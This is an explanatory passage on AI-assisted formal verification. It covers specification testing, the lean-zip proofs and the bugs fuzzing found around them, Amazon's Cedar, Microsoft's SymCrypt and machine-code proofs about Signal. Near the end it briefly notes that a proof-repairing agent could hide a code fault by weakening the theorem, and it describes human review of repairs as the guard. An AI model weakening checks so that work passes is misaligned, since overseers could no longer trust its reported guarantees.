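A team can also test a specification before anyone writes the program. The team checks that the specification accepts an input paired with its correct output, then changes the output and checks that the specification rejects it. In the sorting example, pairing the input [2, 1, 1] with the output [] exposes the weak version. Lahiri reports that this method found the gap in the specification that experts had called strong. Across the whole evaluation, it also found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones caused by copying and pasting, all five of which the human labellers had missed.

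People who had labelled the specifications by hand had missed all of these.

The examples have to cover the precondition too. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, constructed a specification that accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition excluded all the inputs the function was supposed to handle. A program could be proved to meet that specification and still fail on every one of those inputs. Somebody can detect the problem only by also checking that the precondition accepts the required inputs.

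Models can use the results of such tests to correct their specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), a combination of AI models produced specifications that passed verification for 108 programs in the verification language Dafny. For one program, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was too weak, one that was too strong and a correct one in different attempts. The program passed verification against all three, and only the tests showed which was correct. Four programs had preconditions that were too weak or postconditions that were too strong. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired all four after the researchers told it which bad examples the specifications had accepted.

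Testing a specification against examples is the most broadly useful check, because it can expose specifications that are too weak, too strong or wrong. But the examples cover only the cases somebody chose, and somebody has to know the right answers. For example, a team that has never thought about orders from the same day won't include any in its tests.

### Trying to prove the opposite

EasyProver's attempts to prove the negation catch a different set of errors. If a statement is too strong for the program, or the program has a bug, a disproof shows that the program doesn't satisfy the statement. Ganguly and colleagues cite an earlier system from Harmonic that proved 160 of VERINA's statements and disproved 23, even though at least two of the benchmark's authors had reviewed every task.

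As the sorting example showed, a disproof can't expose a weak specification. A prover could expose one if the team asked it to prove that a deliberately bad program meets the specification. A successful proof about `mySort` would show that "in ascending order" is not enough. AEGIS can already produce faulty programs by making small changes to good ones, but Ganguly and colleagues did not evaluate this part of it. The team could also ask for a proof that no input satisfies the precondition, which would catch the specification that Nair and colleagues constructed. Both checks depend on someone choosing a bad program or a suspicious condition to try.

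### Translating the specification back into English

The last method, which claimcheck uses for Dafny, compares the formal statement with the original request. *New open tool* presents claimcheck as a way to narrow the gap between intended and actual guarantees. One AI model translates the proved statement into English without seeing the request. According to Socket's *claimcheck*, a different model then compares the translation with the request. If the request was "return the same numbers in ascending order" and the translation is "the output is in ascending order", the comparison shows that "the same numbers" is missing.

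The model that translates the formal statement shouldn't be given the written request, because it might then describe what the statement was supposed to mean. The method can find any difference between the statement and the request, including missing conditions, but it can't find a condition missing from both. The comparison also relies on a model's judgment. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong. If a person reads the translation instead of the formal statement, a poor translation may make them more confident in a mistake, as inaccurate comments did in Kaufman and Murali's experiment.

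### Asking the person who wants the program

Some requests have no single correct specification. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], which could mean keeping one copy of each number, giving [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, giving [1, 3, 4]. A model can specify either reading correctly, but only the person who made the request can say which one they meant. If the model picks the wrong reading, all the checks above could still pass if the examples came from the same misreading.

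Allaham and colleagues tried to build this step into the process. One model identified what a task left unspecified and asked up to ten questions about it. A second model, playing the developer, could see the correct specification but had to answer in at most three sentences of plain English. The first model then wrote a clearer description, and a third translated it into Lean. The questions raised GPT-5.6's score by 12 tasks out of 189. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all three jobs, its score fell slightly, mainly because it wrote worse postconditions. Extra information helps only if the model expresses it correctly in Lean. Real customers, unlike the simulated developer, also don't have the correct specification to consult.

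TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, instead asks users about examples. It generates several programs for a request, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks whether a particular output is right. For a function that finds the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Answering "no" tells the system that the result should not contain repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

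The study was small, used benchmark problems and measured judgments of code, so it doesn't show that people would judge specifications equally well. But the questions are much easier than those in the experiments with formulas. A shop manager who could not read a Lean theorem could say whether pressing "cancel" twice should refund a customer twice. Each answer settles one case, and a team could use it to test a specification that covers all the others.

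## lean-zip: a verified compression library and the bugs found around it

Compression has a simple specification: data that is compressed and then decompressed must come back unchanged. In early 2026, Claude agents at the Lean FRO built lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the zlib compression format, and proved that it meets this specification. De Moura uses lean-zip as his example when he argues that proofs can work for production software. In April, an outside researcher fuzzed the library and found two bugs, both in code the proofs don't cover.

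### Rebuilding zlib

Kim Morrison, a research engineer at the Lean FRO, ran the experiment with a general-purpose Claude model. De Moura wrote in February that Claude had written a readable Lean implementation of the format, which passed zlib's existing tests, and had then proved theorems about it. Claude was still working on a faster version and a proof that it gives the same results as the readable one.

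DEFLATE compresses data by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier copies, such as "go back 40 bytes and copy 12", and by giving common symbols shorter bit patterns than rare ones. The zlib and gzip formats add a header to DEFLATE data, and a checksum for detecting damage. ZIP archives usually use DEFLATE too, but they can hold many files and include a directory of their names and sizes.

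Most of the work on lean-zip went into the proofs, which AI agents wrote. *Why Lean?* (2026), which examines the lean-zip repository, counts about 660 AI sessions between 19 February and 22 April. Writing the DEFLATE decompressor took 4 of them and proving it correct took 25. The compressor and the remaining round-trip proofs took about 80. Proofs written by people have required similar extra work. Adam Langley recalls in the blog post *We have proof automation now* (2026) that the team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation.

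De Moura writes that the agents needed "minimal human guidance". According to *Why Lean?*, a human expert decided what to prove and diagnosed the hardest failures. This work may not have taken many hours, but the choice of theorems determined what the project would guarantee.

### The round-trip theorem

This is the main theorem, with simpler names than in the version that de Moura published:

```lean
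theorem zlib_round_trip (input : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : input.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompress (compress input level) = .ok input
```

`input` is any sequence of bytes, and `level` sets how hard the compressor tries to save space. The result `.ok input` means that decompression succeeded and returned exactly the original bytes. If *C* is the compressor, *D* the decompressor and |*d*| the length of *d* in bytes, the theorem is:

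for every *d* with |*d*| < 2^30 and every level *ℓ*, *D*(*C*(*d*, *ℓ*)) = ok(*d*).

The theorem's limit of 2^30 bytes (one gigabyte) excludes a two-gigabyte video, although the functions might handle it correctly. De Moura calls the limit an artifact of the proof. The agents used "fuel", a counter that falls at every step so that a function must eventually stop, and chose a limit that guaranteed enough of it. *Why Lean?* says instead that the limit protects against zip bombs, small files that expand until they fill a computer's memory. De Moura's account of the original limit is more likely to be right because he leads the organization that produced the proof.

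By June, Lean's developers were presenting a version in which the caller supplies the limit, `maxOutputSize`. If *m* is that limit, the new theorem is:

for every *m*, every *d* with |*d*| ≤ *m* and every level *ℓ*, *D*(*C*(*d*, *ℓ*), *m*) = ok(*d*).

The theorem covers inputs of any size if the caller sets the limit high enough, but it doesn't show that the decompressor enforces the limit. A decompressor that ignored *m* and always returned the full output would also satisfy the theorem. Proving protection against zip bombs requires a separate theorem stating that whenever *D* succeeds, its output is at most *m* bytes long.

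### Round trips without compression

The following library also has a perfect round trip:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data

def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data

theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) :
    decompress (compress data) = .ok data := rfl
```

Neither function changes its input, so the round trip always returns the original but saves no space. The proof is the single word `rfl`, which Lean accepts because the two sides are the same once it unfolds the definitions.

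A round-trip theorem does rule out lost information, because if two different files had the same compressed form, the decompressor could return only one of them. For the same reason, a team couldn't fix the specification by requiring every output to be smaller than its input. There are 2^*n* possible files of *n* bits and only 2^*n* − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would share a compressed form. A team could instead prove a limit on how much a file can grow and measure the savings on typical files.

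The theorem also doesn't guarantee that other programs can read lean-zip's output. If the compressor and decompressor both put the bits of each byte in the wrong order, the decompressor would still recover the original data, but no other program could open the files. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas most compressed files that people receive come from other programs, and some come from attackers.

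### Other evidence that lean-zip follows the format

Besides the round trip, the agents proved several theorems about the format itself. One concerns the bit patterns that stand for symbols. If A is 0 and B is 01, a 0 in the compressed data could be an A or the start of a B. DEFLATE avoids this ambiguity by using codes in which no pattern begins with another complete pattern, such as 0 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C. *Why Lean?* reports a theorem, `canonical_prefix_free`, that lean-zip's codes have this property for every valid choice of pattern lengths.

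A related theorem concerns the lengths themselves. A code without such ambiguities can exist only if the lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality:

Σ 2^(−*length*) ≤ 1

The lengths 1, 2 and 2 in the example give ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1, which uses all the available patterns. Lengths 1, 1 and 2 would give 1¼, so no such code exists. The agents proved that the code-building procedure never runs out of patterns at any length.

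Other theorems show that the bit-reading routine agrees with a simpler formal description at every step, and that a checksum is the same whether the program processes a file whole or in pieces. The agents combined about fifteen such results into a round-trip theorem for gzip.

These theorems rule out many mistakes that the main theorem permits. But no proof can show that the formal description of DEFLATE matches the official one, RFC 1951, because RFC 1951 is written in English. Tests provide some of the missing evidence. De Moura overstates this evidence when he says that passing zlib's test suite confirmed that the Lean version behaves like the original, since the tests cover only a sample of files. The tests could still expose a mistake that both halves of the library share, such as the reversed bits, because the correct answers come from outside the library.

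Earlier verifications of DEFLATE handled this problem in the same way. In *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, Senjak and Hofmann (2016) wrote a mathematical specification of the format, partly because they found the official document confusing. They proved that their compressor and decompressor undo each other, but used tests to show that their program worked with other implementations. Senjak (2018), explaining that nobody can verify the specification itself, tested it on the Canterbury Corpus, a standard collection of files for comparing compression programs.

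### Speed, memory and timing

The round-trip theorem compares only values, so a decompressor that returns the right bytes satisfies it however long it takes. In Lean's logic, two functions that give the same output for every input are equal even if their running times differ, so no theorem about the functions themselves can distinguish them. Proving a limit on running time requires a model that counts steps, as `TimeM` did for the AVL tree.

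Morrison (kim-em on GitHub) explains in the *lean-zip* README how to run speed tests but gives no results. The README also lists two known limitations. The functions that process a file in pieces don't limit total output, so a program that accepts files from strangers has to track the output size itself. While lean-zip is extracting an archive, another user of the same computer could also replace a newly made folder with a link to another location, and the extracted files would end up there.

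The library also includes bindings to the original C zlib. The theorem covers only the functions written in Lean, so it guarantees nothing about the C functions called through lean-zip.

Timing matters most when a program handles secrets. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library that leaks its key through its running time. In constant-time code, branches and memory access patterns must not depend on the key.

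A proof that two versions give the same results could make this problem worse. Suppose a server compares a 16-byte secret code with the one a visitor sends. A safe version always checks all 16 bytes, while a faster version stops at the first wrong byte. Both give the same answers, so an AI could correctly prove them equivalent. But the faster version takes slightly longer when more of the leading bytes are right. An attacker who could measure the difference could guess the code one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts instead of up to 2^128. De Moura acknowledges that proofs about timing need specialized languages that describe the hardware in more detail.

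### The fuzzing experiment

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Kiran Gopinathan gave a Claude agent a copy of lean-zip in April 2026 and asked it to find bugs. Gopinathan first removed the theorems, specifications, documentation and C bindings, because an agent that knew about the proofs might have given up early.

The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which together ran the program 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. They targeted compression, gzip and raw DEFLATE decompression, and the extraction of ZIP, tar and compressed tar archives. The agent also wrote 48 attack files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities, and built versions of the program with tools that detect memory errors.

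No memory faults were found in the code Lean generated from the library. Claude, without knowing about the proofs, called the code "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". But four inputs crashed the program and revealed two bugs.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ support code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. It calculated this sum in 64 bits without checking for overflow. If a program asked to read 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read in far more, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Attackers can sometimes use this kind of bug to take control of a program.

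A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The mistake was much the same as the one in `varinteger`, an addition that overflows only near the top of the 64-bit range. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April that makes the program report an out-of-memory error and adds overflow checks wherever the runtime reserves memory.

The other bug was in `Archive.lean`, the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. Each entry in an archive records its compressed size, and the parser requested that much memory without checking the number. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. An attacker could cause a denial of service by uploading such a file to a website that unpacks users' archives. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the recorded size with the actual size of the file, and rejects the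 file.

The two bugs belong to different links in the chain from intention to running program. The overflow is in the runtime, which every proof about a running Lean program assumes to be correct. The denial of service comes from a missing specification, because nobody had stated any theorem about the parser. The same line of code exposed both bugs by passing a number from an untrusted file straight to the runtime. If the parser had checked that number against the file's size, neither attack would have worked on lean-zip, though the runtime fault would have remained for other programs.

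Gopinathan's account is inconsistent about what the experiment tested. It describes the stripped-down library as "purely the verified code", which would make any bug in it an error in verified code. But that library included the archive parser, and Gopinathan later notes that even the original library had no theorems about the parser.

### The dispute over the title

When bumbledraven (2026) posted a link to the article on Hacker News, a commenter called ctmnt objected that Gopinathan had "found no bugs or errors in the proven code". The article's title suggests that Lean had accepted a false proof, which would cast doubt on every other theorem checked in Lean. The round-trip theorem remains true despite the fault in the runtime.

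Users, though, run the whole program. Someone who loses data to a malicious ZIP file will not care whether the fault was in the proved part, the parser or the runtime. The title is misleading about the proof, but it is a fair warning to anyone who assumes that all of a "verified" library has been verified. That warning applies to a company that wants to stop reviewing code, because its reviewers would have read the parser too. One of them might have asked why the program trusted a size from an untrusted source. Reading was less effective for the runtime, where an unchecked addition had survived in every release even though the source code is public.

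The lack of memory faults, which Gopinathan considers the most remarkable result, is weaker evidence for the value of the theorems than it seems. Lean normally prevents a program from reading past the end of an array, as Java and safe Rust also do, so a Lean compression library with no theorems would have much the same protection. The fuzzers were mainly looking for crashes and memory faults, whereas the round-trip theorem concerns whether decompression returns the original bytes.

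Protection from memory faults is still worth having, because they are still being found in zlib, the C original. On 4 November 2026, zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* (2026) announced a release that fixed several. One, which affected versions 1.2.8 to 1.3.2, allowed writes of up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. Claude Opus 5.5 had found another. Some of the problems were in archive handling, as in lean-zip. Miniunz, an extraction program distributed with zlib, could create folders outside the one the user had chosen.

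Proofs can also protect existing C code in this way, without a rewrite. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes how AI agents proved 22 theorems about parts of liblzma, another compression library written in C. The agents needed 1,595 sessions, and people kept control of the specifications. The theorems establish memory safety for inputs that meet stated conditions, and rely on assumptions about other functions the verified code calls. The work also exposed a case where the C language does not define what the program should do.

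### Bugs in earlier verified systems

Two older studies looked for bugs in systems that people had verified by hand. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They used a form of differential testing, compiling each program with several compilers and comparing how the compiled versions behaved. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

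One of these was CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. Its wrong-code bugs were in the front end, which reads the C source and had no proof at the time. The optimization stages did have proofs, and *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' remark that the bugs they had found in this part of all other compilers "are absent" from CompCert. They had spent about six years of processor time trying to break it. They also found that CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor didn't have.

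*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that run across several networked computers and have machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs through testing and code review. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects each system to the network and disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some bugs arose because the proof assumed a more reliable network than real ones, which can lose a message or deliver it twice. The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols that had been proved correct.

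| System | Proved part, where testers found no bugs | Where they found bugs |
|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | Compression and decompression | Archive parser, Lean's runtime |
| CompCert | Optimization stages | Front end, model of the processor |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | Protocols | Connecting code, specifications, verification tools |

The studies used different methods, and none can show that the proved code has no bugs. But in each case the proofs seem to have worked where people applied them, and the remaining bugs were in a fairly small and predictable set of places. Fonseca and colleagues used this pattern to build a testing toolkit that concentrates on the boundaries between verified and unverified code, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. A team with good proofs could spend much less time reviewing the proved code, but should look more closely at the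 parsers, system calls and assumptions around it.

### Zstandard in Lean

In July 2026, Langley wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format that is replacing gzip in many uses. Lean-zip inspired the project, but Langley's proof is narrower and covers only one difficult component. According to Langley, several language models could produce the proof in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota of a $20 monthly subscription. The models first had to change some of the code, because its step-by-step style was hard to reason about. The decompressor is about ten times slower than the standard `zstd` program, and Langley did not publish the code.

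The component builds a table for a method called finite state entropy. DEFLATE's codes use a whole number of bits for each symbol, which wastes space when the ideal length is, say, 1.68 bits. Finite state entropy gets closer to the ideal by giving each symbol rows in the table in proportion to how common it is. Each row contains a symbol, a number of bits to read and a starting number. The decoder outputs the symbol, reads that many bits, and adds their value to the starting number to find the next row.

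In Langley's example, the table has 16 rows and the symbol B has five of them:

| Row | 11 | 15 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits to read | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Possible next rows | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 |

The five ranges cover all 16 rows without overlapping, so for any row that has to come next, exactly one of B's rows leads to it, and the compressor uses that one. The decompressor reads one bit at some of B's rows and two at others, and the average is close to 1.68 bits.

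The theorem states that whenever the function returns a table, four things are true:

1. The table has the right number of rows.
2. Each symbol has the number of rows that its probability calls for.
3. Every possible next row exists.
4. For each symbol in use and each possible next row, exactly one of the symbol's rows leads there.

The third property would let a fast decoder skip the check that a row exists. In C, skipping that check without such a guarantee might lead to a memory fault. Together, the four properties describe the table in much more detail than a round-trip theorem would.

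The four properties still don't determine the table completely. Shuffling the rows of a correct table would leave all four true, because none of them depends on the order of the rows, but a decoder using the shuffled table would misread ordinary Zstandard files. The theorem also applies only when the function returns a table, so a function that always reported failure would satisfy it. Langley's unit tests would catch both faults, because they compare the function's output with three sample tables in the format's official description.

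## Amazon's Cedar: proofs about a model, tests on the running code

Claude wrote lean-zip in Lean, so the proofs about it concern the same functions that users compile. Few companies would write a product in Lean, but Amazon Web Services still used proofs when it built Cedar, an open-source language for rules about who may access what. The team wrote Cedar twice, as a short model in Lean and as a production program in Rust. It proves theorems about the model, then runs millions of random tests to check that the Rust program gives the same answers. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) call this verification-guided development in *How We Built Cedar*.

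### How Cedar decides a request

An application that uses Cedar keeps its access rules, called policies, separate from the rest of its code. When a user attempts a sensitive action, the application calls Cedar's authorizer, which decides whether to allow it. The team's example is TinyTodo, a small program for shared to-do lists. One of its policies permits people to do anything with a list they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists.

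The authorizer collects the policies whose conditions the request meets. In simplified form, the Lean model then decides as follows:

```lean
if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty then .allow else .deny
```

Cedar therefore allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. It refuses an intern's request to create a list, even if other policies permit it.

A policy can also fail while Cedar evaluates it. If its writer typed `resource.pwner` instead of `resource.owner`, Cedar would look for an attribute that doesn't exist, hit an error and ignore the policy. If the policy permits something, the mistake can only lead to a refusal, but a policy that forbids something would silently stop forbidding it. Cedar's validator is meant to catch such mistakes before anyone uses the policy, by comparing it with a schema that lists the kinds of users and resources in the application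 and their attributes.

### What the theorems guarantee

Disselkoen and colleagues list seven properties that they proved about the model. Let *P* be the set of permitting policies that a request satisfies, and *F* the set of forbidding ones. Two of the theorems are:

- Default deny: if *P* is empty, the decision is deny.
- Forbid trumps permit: if *F* is not empty, the decision is deny.

A third, "explicit allow", states that if the decision is allow, then *P* is not empty. This is equivalent to default deny because Cedar has only two possible decisions.

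An authorizer that refused every request would satisfy all three. The team's list omits the guarantee that Cedar allows a request when *P* is not empty and *F* is empty, but anyone can see it in the line of code above. The model is therefore the real specification, like de Moura's three-line tree function, and the theorems confirm that it has consequences the team wanted.

The most difficult proof establishes that if the validator accepts a policy, evaluating that policy on requests that fit the schema never produces a type error, such as the one from `pwner`. The validator model is 532 lines long, and the proofs about it take 4,686 lines, most of them for this result. The team also proved that every function in the model terminates, which closes the loophole in `plus2_spec`.

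None of this shows that a company has written the right policies. If TinyTodo's owners forget to forbid interns from deleting lists, Cedar will correctly enforce the incomplete rules. Cedar does offer some help when policies change. Another of its tools translates the old and new policies into logical formulas, and an automatic solver searches for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the administrator knows that tidying up the policies hasn't changed what they allow.

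### Why the team wrote Cedar twice

In testing, the Lean authorizer was faster than the Rust one, with a median of 6 microseconds per request compared with 10. But few programmers know Lean, and it lacks many of the libraries that production software needs. Engineers tracing a failure might have to step through the C code that Lean generates. C also does little to protect memory, so a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole. The fault that Gopinathan's fuzzers later found in Lean's runtime was similar to what the team feared.

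The team could instead have written only the Rust version and proved theorems about it. In 2024 the team judged that the tools for doing this, such as Aeneas, supported too little of Rust's standard library and would have forced programmers to write unnatural code.

The model and the Rust program are separate, so a proof about the model doesn't automatically apply to the Rust program. The theorems hold for the model's answer to every input. The tests show that the Rust program gives the same answer as the model on every input the team has tested. The theorems therefore hold for the Rust program on those inputs, but for any other input the tests only make it likely that they hold.

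How much the tests can reveal depends on their inputs. If a policy, a set of users and a request were generated separately, they would rarely be related, and most tests would end in an error message. The team's main generator therefore starts with a schema, fills it with matching data, and then generates policies and requests about that data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions it generated were just `true` or `false`, which test very little. For an additional generator, the share was 9.7% of Boolean expressions. Amazon runs each test target for six hours a day.

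### Four bugs from proofs, 21 from tests

By early 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues had counted these bugs:

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proving theorems about the model | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust program with the model | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust program directly | 11 |

One of the four bugs found through the proofs made the validator run forever on certain inputs. The random tests missed it because they were extremely unlikely to produce such an input. Lean requires a proof that every recursive function stops, so the team could not finish the definition without discovering the problem.

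Comparing the Rust program with the model exposed differences in details that a reviewer could easily miss. The Rust program accepted octal numbers in internet addresses, but the model didn't. A program that treats a leading zero as a sign of octal reads 010.0.0.1 as 8.0.0.1, so a rule about one address could apply to another. In another case, the model wrongly rejected the valid address `::`, which shows that the comparison tests the specification as well as the code.

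The two versions also gave different lengths for the same text. "Café" has four letters but takes five bytes in the most common encoding, and nobody had settled which number Cedar should return. The team eventually removed the feature because it confused users more than it helped them. A theorem could have established that either version computed length correctly by its own definition, but people had to decide whether the feature was worth keeping.

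The two methods mostly examined different things, so the totals don't show that testing is five times as good as proof. Eight of the bugs were in the parser and formatter, which had no Lean model. Testing also found some problems first, including three validator bugs, before the team had finished the soundness proof.

The team also published nine bugs that its random tests missed. The most worrying was in the Rust version of `in`, the operation that checks whether, for example, a user belongs to a group. The test generators never produced an input that triggered it. Default deny still held for the model, but a proof about the model doesn't prevent the production program from getting group membership wrong.

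### SymCrypt: proofs about the Rust code

Microsoft took the approach that Cedar's team had rejected. Its engineers are writing new algorithms in Rust for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library used by Windows and the Azure cloud. Aeneas translates their code into Lean, and the theorems are about that translation instead of a separate model. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announced complete proofs for SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The verified code was already in the preview versions of Windows that Microsoft gives to volunteers, and work on three more algorithms was under way.

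Cryptography suits this method because what the program should do is already settled. ML-KEM has a published standard that describes it step by step, whereas Cedar's designers had to choose what the length of a text means. Microsoft's Lean specification follows the standard loop by loop, so a reviewer can compare the two directly. The team can also run the specification on the official test values.

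One function in ML-KEM, `ntt`, converts a polynomial with 256 coefficients into a form that is quicker to multiply. Leaving out the conversions between number types, its theorem is:

if *a* represents a valid polynomial, then `ntt`(*a*) = ok(*b*), where *b* is valid and equals NTT(*a*).

NTT is the operation as the standard defines it. The `ok` rules out panics, and the equation fully specifies the function's output. No tests are needed to check this function against a separate model.

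The proofs leave other gaps. SymCrypt uses special processor instructions for speed, and Lean can't inspect the processor itself, so people write small models of some of these instructions and review them by hand. Users also have to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler. The theorems don't cover timing. In 2025 Microsoft described a separate tool, Revizor, that examines compiled code for leaks caused by processor optimizations.

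People can also make mistakes when translating a standard into a formal language. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports that the formal specification of ML-KEM in libcrux, a verified library from the company Cryspen, used the wrong rounding constant in one function. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen at the time, but it gave the file and line number so others could check. Code that matches a faulty specification contains the same mistake, which official test values can expose.

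### Signal: a plan for the source code, a proof about machine code

In April 2026, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO announced Signal Shot at a workshop in Paris. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes it as a challenge to the community to verify the Signal messenger. The plan, which resembles Microsoft's, is for tools to extract Signal's Rust code into Lean and for AI agents to prove theorems about it. It builds on earlier work by Cryspen, whose *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the company helped verify one of Signal's newer components from the design stage onwards.

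Some of Signal's code will be hard to translate. Runtime Verification, the company where Klaus and colleagues built their Rust pipeline, plans to join the programme. Its *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* warns that parts of Signal rely heavily on `unsafe` Rust, and the company wants to evaluate more tools before it promises to cover those parts. When its tools can't translate a function, the company verifies a rewritten version. This leaves the same gap as in Cedar, because the proof covers the rewrite and not the code that runs. Closing the gap takes either a further proof or tests like Amazon's to check that the two versions behave the same way.

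Signal Shot was still recruiting and planning in the spring. On 10 November, Google DeepMind published a proof about Signal in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026). The proof starts from machine code, the instructions that the processor executes, rather than from source code. Readers don't have to trust the Rust compiler or a translator such as Aeneas to believe the theorems, but they do have to trust a formal description of how an ARM processor carries out each instruction. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof during the four-week project.

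The theorems cover Signal's security promises to its users. One is forward secrecy, which means that a key stolen today can't be used to read earlier messages. Another is that a conversation becomes secure again after an intruder loses access to the phone. To test whether the specifications were strong enough to rule out real mistakes, the team put two old Signal bugs back into test copies of the program. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents proved that each bug violated one of the security theorems. Two bugs are a small sample, but this kind of check would have shown that the sorting specification `mySort` satisfied was too weak.

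The compiled program was a small command-line program, not the Signal app. It used Signal's library to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists what the proof leaves out, including group chats, the phone apps, key generation and leaks through timing or power use. The proof also assumes that the basic cryptographic methods are secure. Against a future attacker with a quantum computer, it covers only the secrecy of the opening handshake, and it does so in a symbolic model, which assumes encryption is unbreakable instead of calculating an attacker's chance of breaking it.

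### When the code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program, and companies change their programs constantly. The best-known figures on the effort involved come from seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proofs took about 20, including developing reusable tools and libraries.

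The number of changed lines was a poor guide to how much work a later change took. The team took a day to add a system call that combined several existing ones, and less than a week to verify it. Another change affected under 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it introduced a new kind of access right that broke facts that proofs throughout the kernel depended on.

Cedar, SymCrypt and DeepMind's Signal proof differ in which changes require new proof work:

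| Change | Cedar | SymCrypt | DeepMind's Signal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster code with the same behaviour | Rerun the tests | Translate again and repair the proofs | Prove the theorems for the new machine code |
| New compiler version | Rerun the tests | Translate again, and trust the new compiler | Prove the theorems for the new machine code |
| New requirement | Change the model, proofs and Rust code | Change the specification, proofs and Rust code | Change the specification and code, then prove the theorems again |

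Because Cedar's proofs are about a model, programmers can reorganize the Rust code without changing a proof, and test cases saved from earlier runs catch many mistakes before the daily tests begin. DeepMind's approach leaves the smallest gap between the proofs and the running code but is the most sensitive to change. Its theorems are about version 0.105.4 of Signal's library, compiled in a particular way. If every update took another four weeks, the proofs would always lag behind a library with monthly releases.

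How much that matters depends on how easily AI can repair proofs, and the evidence from 2026 is encouraging but limited. Lean FRO (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days, with 39,000 lines of Lean. An expert estimated that the same work would have taken five to six months without AI, roughly four to five times as long, but nobody did it without AI to test that estimate. Claude repaired broken proofs and applied established patterns to new cases. Sergey still had to find new proof strategies, and handling function calls alone took two days.

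*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents moved CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. CompCert originally took many person-years, but the agents began with a finished proof, so its first developers had already made the hard decisions about what to prove and how.

Microsoft writes that agents repair proofs after programmers reorganize the code and that work that once took months now goes much faster, but it gives no figures. Runtime Verification says a typical first project takes two engineers four to eight weeks and covers a single function or a small module. That is two to four person-months, so a company would have to choose carefully which code to verify.

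Some maintenance comes from dependencies rather than the company's own code. Runtime Verification found early on that Aeneas, Mathlib and the specification libraries it needed each required a different version of Lean. It couldn't combine them in one project until the maintainers of several independent projects agreed on a common version.

### What people still read

When proofs are easy to repair, it becomes more important to review what they prove. A proof can break because it needs updating or because the new code is wrong, and an agent could hide a fault in the code by weakening the theorem. Microsoft accepts a repair only if the theorem still states the intended guarantee and rests on no unreviewed assumptions. Its engineers review the formal version of each standard, the main theorems and the models of processor instructions. For programmers who don't know Lean, a web page shows what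 each theorem assumes and guarantees, so the person who wrote a function can object if its theorem is too weak.

Cedar's specification is short enough to read in full. In 2024 the Lean model had 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 lines of production Rust. But the parser, which made up 4,114 of the Rust lines, had no model, so neither the theorems nor the comparison could replace a reviewer there. Disselkoen and colleagues present their method as a way to find bugs that code review and unit tests miss, and don't suggest dropping either practice.

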